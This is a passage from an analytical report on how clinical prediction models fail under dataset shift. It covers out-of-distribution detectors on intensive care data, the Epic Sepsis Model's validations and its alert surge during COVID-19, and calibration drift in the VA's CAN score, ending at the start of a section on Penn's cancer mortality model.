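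The autoencoder, one of the density-based detectors, scores patients by reconstruction error. If two standardized blood tests have a correlation of 0.9, an autoencoder that can store only one number per patient might learn to store their average and return it for both tests. It would return results of 2 and 2 unchanged, but it would return results of 2 and −1 as 0.5 and 0.5, for a total squared error of 4.5.

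The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how values vary together:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here *z* is the patient's list of values, *μ* is the average in the training data, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which ones vary together. A patient whose values break the usual pattern is rated more unusual than one who is equally far from the average but fits the pattern.

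| Results on the two tests | Reconstruction error | Ordinary distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 and −1 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 14.1 | 10.3 |

The patient with 2 and −1 is closer to the average than the patient with 2 and 2, but has a much rarer combination of results, which both methods detect. The simple autoencoder misses the patient with 10 and 10 because the results are extreme but still match each other. The benchmark's Mahalanobis detector applied the formula to values inside the prediction network, with separate averages for patients who died and patients who survived.

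### Another database and the same hospital

The benchmark used data from adults who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care, 54,826 from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The researchers trained an ordinary network, a ResNet (in which shortcuts let information skip layers) and a transformer (described below) to predict death in hospital.

Far-OOD patients came from the other database, while near-OOD patients came from the training database but belonged to a group left out of training. The table gives detection AUROCs for an autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance inside a ResNet, and the maximum probability in an ordinary network.

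| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.512 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.134 |
| Over 70, eICU | 70 or younger | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| Over 70, MIMIC-IV | 70 or younger | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.524 |
| Women, MIMIC-IV | Men | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.471 |
| First admitted to the cardiovascular unit, MIMIC-IV | First admitted to other units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
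| Surgery on the day of admission, MIMIC-IV | Other admission types | 0.631 | 0.622 | 0.572 |

Patients from the other database were easy to detect unless the detector relied on predicted probabilities. The figure of 0.134 means that in about 87% of pairs, the network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about the eICU patient than about the MIMIC-IV one. Training on eICU made the overconfidence much milder, possibly because eICU includes patients from many hospitals.

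Near-perfect detection of another database does not prove that its patients have different illnesses. The features include how many times staff took each measurement, so a detector could distinguish hospitals by their charting habits alone. Such differences need not make the predictions worse, as the 2020 moves between databases showed.

Within a hospital, detection was close to chance for most groups. Patients from outside the cardiovascular unit were the easiest to detect, perhaps because that unit treats a distinctive mix of patients. The admission-type test, reported in an appendix, is the most similar to the 2020 emergency experiment, although its unfamiliar group included every patient who didn't have surgery on the day of admission. No detector scored above 0.633.

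The same appendix reports that when the autoencoder's threshold was set for a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 94%. If unfamiliar patients are the positives, the detector would flag 94% of familiar patients to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If familiar patients are the positives, as some researchers define them, it would let through 94% of unfamiliar patients along with 95% of familiar ones. Either way, the detector would do about as well as scores assigned at random, so a hospital could not use it.

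Some of these poor results may be unavoidable. If men and women in intensive care have nearly the same vital signs, no method can use those signs to tell them apart. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and cite rescaled features as clearer evidence that the detectors need to improve. Multiplying one feature by 10 ought to be detectable, but the best AUROCs were only 0.844 on eICU and 0.784 on MIMIC-IV. Even this evidence is somewhat imperfect, since multiplying a value close to zero hardly changes it.

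The benchmark also reports the accuracy of the mortality predictions for familiar patients but not for the groups left out. It therefore can't show which of the missed groups the model predicted badly, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

### Transformers and extreme activations

The transformer was much less overconfident than the other two networks. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which updates each feature's internal values with information from the other features, using weights computed separately for each patient. When one eICU feature was multiplied by 1,000, the AUROC of maximum probability was 0.71 for the transformer, 0.17 for the ResNet and 0.14 for the ordinary network.

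*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) gives a plausible reason for the transformer's advantage. The proof of overconfidence requires a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs within each region, and attention breaks that requirement. Transformers can still be overconfident, though. When the team plotted a transformer's confidence on invented two-feature data for the 2023 benchmark, it rose in some directions away from the training data. The transformer also lost its advantage when the detector used distances. The Mahalanobis method did better with the ResNet on both databases, even though the transformer was the best of the three models at predicting death.

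The 2024 remedy keeps the original network and looks for a side effect of overconfidence. A network's final score is a weighted sum of the activations, or unit outputs, in the layer before it. The weights are fixed, so the score can grow without limit only if at least one activation does too. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the novelty score for activations above a cutoff *τ*:

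$$\text{new score} = f(x) + \lambda\,\lVert \max(k(x)-\tau,\,0)\rVert_2$$

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the original novelty score, *k*(*x*) is the list of activations and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If the cutoff is 5 and the activations are 2, 8 and 9, the excesses are 0, 3 and 4, and the penalty before multiplying by *λ* is √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5. For their tabular data, the researchers set the cutoff 10% above the 99.9th percentile of activations in a validation set of familiar patients, so choosing it requires no data from unfamiliar patients.

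The penalty worked well on the failure it was designed for. When an eICU feature was multiplied by 1,000, the penalty raised the ResNet's AUROC for maximum probability from 0.13 to 0.94. With a factor of 10, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.70. The penalty made almost no difference to the Mahalanobis method, which didn't depend on confidence, and little to the transformer. The Gram detector improved only from 0.07 to 0.24 at the factor of 1,000. When each intensive care database served as the unfamiliar population, adding the penalty brought every detector above chance.

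Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test the remedy on patient groups within a hospital. There is little reason to expect it to help much there, because the penalty is close to zero without an extreme activation, and an emergency patient with ordinary measurements may never cause one. They found that recalibrating the model's probabilities improved detection only marginally, as expected, since rescaling a model's score usually leaves patients in the same order of confidence.

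### Foundation models for tables

The 2023 benchmark is still in use. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), for example, reuses its eICU age and ethnicity groups and its rescaled features to test a new detector on a transformer. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are a newer kind of prediction model, trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial datasets. A hospital would give such a model a table of past patients and their outcomes, known as the context, and it would predict a new patient's outcome without further training.

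The robustness of tabular foundation models to unfamiliar data is underexplored, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests the predictions of nine of them under dataset shift. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) presents a single pretrained model that estimates density, or how common a data point is, from the context alone, and tests it as a detector on a general collection of anomaly datasets.

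The ReLU proof may not describe these models well. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, analyze a simplified version of in-context prediction, in which predicted probabilities for inputs far from the context fall back to the prior, roughly the overall frequency of each outcome. This is more sensible than predicting a risk of 0.005%, but it's a poor way to detect unfamiliar patients when the outcome is rare. If 13% of past patients died, a patient unlike any of them would get a predicted risk near 13%. Measured by entropy, that prediction would look more certain than a well-supported risk of 30% for a familiar patient.

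Wu and colleagues also show that the usual tests overstate how well the detectors work. They distinguish a new entity, such as an unfamiliar user or region, from a new class, such as a product category absent from the context. A random split puts rows from the same entities in both the context and the test set. When Wu and colleagues instead took the familiar-class test rows from new entities, the AUROCs of eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16. On one dataset, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar entities, 0.51 for new entities of known classes and 0.76 for an unknown class. The model was therefore less confident on the harmless new entities than on the unknown class the detector was supposed to find.

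Wu and colleagues' own detector, CCD, leaves each group of entities out of the context in turn and scores its rows using the remaining groups. This gives it examples of harmless novelty before any new entity arrives. CCD outperformed 16 existing detectors on 14 tables. A hospital group could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time. The results don't carry over directly to predicting death, because every patient either dies or survives and there is no unknown class. Wu and colleagues also want a detector to accept new entities, whereas a detector scores well on the intensive care benchmarks by flagging new groups of patients. A hospital needs something between the two, a detector that flags the groups on which its model predicts badly.

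*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) aims for this more directly with a monitor called CALD. It needs an anchor set of familiar patients with known outcomes and a batch of new patients, whose outcomes can be unknown. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of TabPFN or TabICL to predict the anchor patients' outcomes correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions for the new batch. If the new patients resemble the anchor patients, these goals conflict, and the error on the anchor set stays relatively high. If they are sufficiently different, the model can change its predictions for them with little loss of accuracy on the anchor patients, so the anchor error ends up lower.

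An unusually low anchor error therefore triggers the alarm. To decide what counts as unusual, Nguyen and colleagues first run the procedure on *K* batches of familiar data. If they set the alarm at the lowest 5% of those results, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% with 99 batches.

In the reported results, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts in 14 datasets, and had the best balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. The datasets included the image set CIFAR-10 as well as ordinary tables of records. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover the main comparison, because the researchers used known out-of-distribution data to choose the learning rates. Their theorem that the anchor error will be lower applies only to data very far from the context, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. Measurements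 on nine of those ten datasets did show the mechanism behind the theorem. For moderate shifts, these measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

They also tested a version of TabPFN designed to withstand drift, and shifts still harmed it on every dataset where they had harmed the original model. If that holds for hospital records, it will still be necessary to detect harmful shifts with the newer models.

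CALD does not need outcomes for the new patients, which removes the longest delay in detection, but it tests a batch of patients rather than each patient individually. If only a few patients in a batch are unfamiliar, the signal will probably be weak, just as their deaths barely change a hospital's overall mortality.

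## The Epic Sepsis Model across hospitals and during COVID-19

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals have since used it in patient care. Researchers found that it ranked patients much less accurately than Epic had reported, and that its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. During the first COVID-19 wave, its alerts rose so sharply that one hospital turned them off. Differences between these patients and those used to develop the model probably explain part of these problems, but Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as a correct prediction, which accounts for much of the gap between their accuracy figures.

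### The model and Epic's claim

The original model is a logistic regression fitted with a penalty that keeps its weights small. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to all its customers, who make up about 41% of the US inpatient market. Epic's documentation for the sepsis model reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

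### Michigan's test of 38,455 hospitalizations

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. The hospitalizations took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), so the results appeared 20 months after the study period ended.

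At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021). These figures and the 83% specificity that Patel and colleagues list can be used to estimate numbers of hospitalizations.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,110 | 6,950 |
| No alert | 1,700 | 29,810 | 31,510 |
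| Total | 2,540 | 35,920 | 38,460 |

Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Hospitalizations without an alert were only slightly less likely to involve sepsis than hospitalizations overall (about 5.4% compared with 6.6%).

The AUROC of 0.63 measures only how well the model ranked patients. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (2026) summarizes it as the model correctly flagging sepsis risk 63% of the time. That wording is easy to misread as the share of sepsis cases the model caught, which was 33%.

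The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 7% of the sepsis cases were patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came too late to help. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

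Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also objected to the suggestion that the model was a company secret. In a statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic pointed out that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read accuracy figures on an Epic website. This answers the secrecy concern well for customers, but other researchers still need access through an institution to see those documents.

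### The rise in alerts during COVID-19

Michigan had paused the alerts more than a year before the validation appeared. It did so in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues later presented the pause as a response to dataset shift.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, to see whether the volume matched the nurses' reports. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

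| Start of week, in days after the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week starting 21 days before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the week starting 21 days after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more among smaller ones.

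Wong and colleagues say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. If the only change had been the departure of patients without alerts, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), so the cancellations alone can't explain the increase. Judging by the weekly figures, the share rose in two phases. In the first two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by 13%, so most of the increase in the share came from the fall in patient numbers. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by only 5%, but alerts rose by 44%. Those extra alerts presumably came from the COVID-19 patients filling the beds.

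The extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, and viral infections can also cause sepsis, so a model that worked as well as before would have produced more alerts. But alerts would also have increased if the model mistook an ordinary COVID-19 fever for sepsis.

Alert counts alone cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. Suppose that 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, as in Michigan's validation, or 114 of the 953 a day. If that proportion stayed the same, 164 of the later 1,363 daily alerts were correct. If the model found no additional sepsis, 114 were correct, or about 8%. The counts also don't show how many patients with sepsis got no alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

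The pause was defensible in both cases. False alarms would have risen from 839 a day to about 1,200 or 1,250 across the 24 hospitals when staff were already stretched. Hospitals had also designed their responses to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a COVID-19 patient.

Another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, provides some mixed, indirect evidence. It predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In one Michigan study that Patel and colleagues include, its AUROC was 0.80 for both 607 COVID-19 patients and 21,740 other patients. In another study, of 500 COVID-19 patients, it was 0.63. So a new disease need not ruin a model's ability to rank patients by risk, but the sepsis model could have performed differently.

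Staff complaints reveal false alarms quickly but are a poor way to find missed cases. Michigan acted within a month because the problem bothered the people receiving the alerts. If the pandemic had instead lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, there would have been fewer alerts and the nurses would have had nothing to complain about.

### Nine hospitals with the same formula

In 2023 Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital.

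| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospital A, which had the most encounters, the model was barely better than chance. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower the AUROC by itself, but Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. A chemotherapy patient, for instance, may have a fever and an abnormal blood count without sepsis. They think the model may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

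The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC depends heavily on two hospitals, A and B. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only about −0.2 without those two. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis, other illnesses and cancer, which are likely to occur together.

### Predictions made before treatment

In 2024, Kamran and colleagues examined the timing problem directly, using the scores of 77,000 adults hospitalized at the University of Michigan, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the results depend on which predictions are included.

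| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |

A hypothetical patient shows how the figures can differ so much. At 8:00 the patient's score is 4. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, takes a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's predictors, so at 9:15 the score jumps to 12. The model has identified the patient if researchers include scores from the whole stay, but has missed the case if they include only scores from before the blood culture. A doctor who waited for the alert would have started treatment too late.

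The AUROC of 0.87 is above Epic's claimed range, and it comes from the same hospital where the 2021 validation found 0.63. Dataset shift may have contributed to the gap between Epic's claim and that validation, but the timing of the predictions could explain all of it. Unlike performance drift, this fault can be present from the first day. A hospital that monitored the model using whole-stay predictions could have recorded an AUROC of 0.87 every month without discovering that the alerts were of little use.

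### The 2026 meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They report 34 sites in the abstract but 40 in the results. For the sepsis model, they found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

Only the two Michigan studies and the nine-hospital comparison concern sepsis. The pooled figure therefore covers few of the hundreds of hospitals that have used the model. Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance, and they warn that the average does not predict how the model will perform at a particular site. They advise hospitals to run a model in silent mode first.

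Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is correct for sepsis, since all three sepsis studies tested the original model. Epic's current sepsis model lets hospitals adapt it to their own patients, and Epic said the paper's main conclusion, that local validation and customization help, matched the guidance it already gives customers. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model, while 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

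### The current adult model

The most extensive test of the new version is Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They note that several external validations of the original had found poor ranking and calibration, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), which was conducted in two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely causes.

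Epic released the replacement in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and all four health systems in the study did so before using it. The new model then generated their alerts while the original ran silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
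|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

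The new model beat the original at every site and every threshold. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and when it caught 60% of sepsis cases, at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new model also held up better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test.

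Differences in patients partly explain the differences between the sites. At Emory and MetroHealth, half the encounters lasted about five hours or less. Patients who soon go home are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, so they raise the AUROC without making the model better at difficult cases. This would also help explain why the original model reached 0.84 at one site, slightly above Epic's old claim, after performing so badly in the meta-analysis.

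Scores from the Epic Sepsis Model are not comparable between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

The 60% leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if there was no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test, because those scores were unreliable. They then had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning for only 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). At the other three sites it did so for about half. Clinicians may already have recognized sepsis in many of the excluded patients, so the loss in practice is probably smaller than these figures indicate.

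Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert could help create a case that then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

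Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new model in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the same definition of sepsis as in the four-system study. This is within the range of the live results, so the alerts probably did not inflate those results by much.

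The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94 with the sepsis definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that switched definitions between two audits could mistake the difference for performance drift, or miss real drift because of it.

Easy cases also raised the overall AUROC that Dutta and colleagues reported. About 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and the AUROC was 0.92 for those patients but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the overall AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that drop may come from a different mix of patients, because a measure that reflects how many alerts are correct rose at the same time. Excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order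 made no difference, but Sepsis-3 already uses those events to mark the onset of sepsis, so excluding them could hardly have changed the result.

The study detected no decline from week to week, but it lasted less than six months, which is too short to rule out the gradual drift that researchers have found in other deployed risk scores.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) raises a further doubt about the favourable figures. Across 31,951 hospitalizations, the AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, but 0.62 when every score counted as a separate prediction. A nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so the second figure may be closer to what the nurse can learn from it. The four-system study found a smaller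 gap. Its AUROCs for predictions about the next four hours were 0.75 to 0.86.

### The paediatric model

Epic also distributes a sepsis model for children, developed by Nationwide Children's Hospital. A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested it on 166,943 emergency department encounters at eight New York facilities. According to TechTarget, the model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. That works out to about 68 cases identified and 121 missed, with roughly 2,270 alerts.

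Only 0.1% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a system that never produced an alert would have been right 99.9% of the time. The model was right about 99% of the children without an alert, which is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, although TechTarget cites this figure as a reason for clinicians to be nearly certain that such a child does not have sepsis.

Sensitivity, the share of cases caught, was 22% for Black children. It was also lower for children under five and at emergency departments in smaller community hospitals. The disparity for Black children is worrying, but its size is uncertain because there were few cases. For example, if 41 of the 189 children with sepsis were Black, a sensitivity of 22% would mean the model caught nine cases, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 37%.

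Epic replied that the study had judged the model by the Phoenix criteria for sepsis, which differ from the model's, and that each organization validates and configures the model for its own patients. This difference in criteria could explain some of the missed cases, as it did in the 2021 argument over the adult model. Epic also cited a 2025 study in which children with sepsis received intravenous fluids significantly faster after Children's Healthcare of Atlanta introduced the model. The study appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which covered two emergency departments where an alert to the nurse led clinicians to meet about the child.

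The Atlanta and New York findings are compatible. Alerts can speed up treatment for the children who get them even if most children with sepsis get none. The New York researchers were more concerned about the children without alerts, because staff who trust the system might take longer to evaluate them.

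## Slow decline in deployed risk scores for veterans and cancer patients

Two other deployed models got worse during the pandemic without the flood of alerts that Epic's sepsis model produced. One ranks American veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death, and the other predicts which cancer patients will die within six months. Researchers published the decline of the cancer model after two years and that of the veterans' model after more than five. The AUROC stayed fairly stable in both cases, and much of the change seems to have come from rarer outcomes or missing blood tests rather than from a new kind of patient.

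### Kidney injury models from 2003

Researchers had documented years earlier that models in veterans' hospitals lost calibration while their AUROC held steady. Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions and tested them on patients from the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the 2003 average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter by the end.

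Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers both kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. Among the seven models, random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions did. The patients had also become older, with higher rates of cancer and diabetes. Flexible models may have handled these changes better, as one did in Dockès and colleagues' simulation. Davis and colleagues (2017) concluded that hospitals should update a model when its drift speeds up, not only on a fixed schedule.

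### A risk score for five million veterans

The Veterans Health Administration (VA) computes a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score every week for more than five million veterans in primary care. A logistic regression estimates each veteran's probability of hospitalization or death within 90 days, and the software converts that probability into a rank from 0 to 99. Staff use the rank to choose veterans for extra care and to decide where to put services. Several VA offices treat a score of 90 or more, roughly the top 10%, as high risk.

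In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5 of the score. Its developers fitted this version to 2016 records, and the VA began using it in January 2019. For each December from 2016 to 2020, the researchers recalculated every veteran's score, then checked outcomes the following March. This gave them 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans.

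The positive predictive value, the share of flagged veterans who had the outcome, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues calculate that this rise amounts to 18,288 additional false positives, on top of roughly 450,000. The F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value with the share of outcomes caught, fell from 26.6% to 22.0%. The share of unflagged veterans who avoided the outcome improved from 97.8% to 98.3%. Accuracy and the share of outcomes caught did not change notably over the full period.

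The yearly figures, some of them calculated here from the published percentages, show what happened.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Veterans with the outcome | Share of outcomes caught | Flagged veterans with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
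| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

### Changed patients or rarer outcomes

Kolla and colleagues name two causes, changes in the patients' data and a fall in how often the outcome occurred, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. Their figures make a rough estimate possible. Because the score is a rank, it flags about 10% of veterans every year, whatever their actual risk. The positive predictive value is therefore

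$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{share of outcomes caught} \times \text{outcome rate}}{\text{share of veterans flagged}}$$

In 2016 this was 48.4% × 3.76% / 9.99%, or 18.2%. If the score had caught the same share of outcomes in 2020, when the outcome rate was 2.97%, the result would have been 14.4%. The actual figure was 14.2%, so rarer outcomes account for nearly all of the fall, and the score identified veterans who would die or enter hospital about as well as it had in 2016.

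The evidence that changes in patient data contributed to the drift is weaker. Nineteen of the model's inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and several laboratory results and vital signs. Kolla and colleagues refitted the model on 2016 records without the inputs they suspected, but the drift did not shrink on any measure. They still call these variables significant contributors in their abstract, which is more than that experiment supports. They did not measure whether the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed.

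A rarer outcome doesn't necessarily mean that veterans were healthier. Many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic, and a veteran who was ill enough for admission but stayed at home would count as a false positive. This effect can't be seen in the combined outcome, which does not separate deaths from hospitalizations.

The timing also suggests that something besides the pandemic may have contributed, perhaps a change in admissions or in how staff recorded them. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but some between 2019 and 2020. The largest fall in positive predictive value, nearly three points, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, which neither comparison covers. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020. Even if hospitalizations and deaths had halved in the last two and a half weeks of that period, the full 90-day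 rate would have dropped by about a tenth, but it dropped by a fifth.

As in Davis's kidney models, the AUROC stayed stable while calibration got worse, particularly for the veterans at highest predicted risk. Ordinary recalibration would not improve the flags' positive predictive value, because it keeps the veterans in the same order and the score would still flag the same 10%. To restore the old value, the VA would have to flag fewer veterans.

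### The palliative care measure

The VA also uses the score to judge its care. One quality measure is the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues calculated an adapted version of this measure, which changed little, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. But among high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

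In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, the senior researcher on the study, worried that a steady measure could mislead policymakers when the group it measures has changed. That is a fair concern about comparing years, but it is less clear that the visits were wasted. Parikh acknowledged that palliative care can help people who are not about to die. Good palliative care might also have kept some of these veterans out of hospital.

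### Missing blood tests at the Penn cancer clinics

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics have used a mortality model since January 2019. Before each appointment, it estimates the patient's risk of dying within 180 days, using diagnoses, blood tests and other data from the previous six months. If the risk is above 10%, the clinician gets a prompt to consider discussing the patient's goals and wishes for care.

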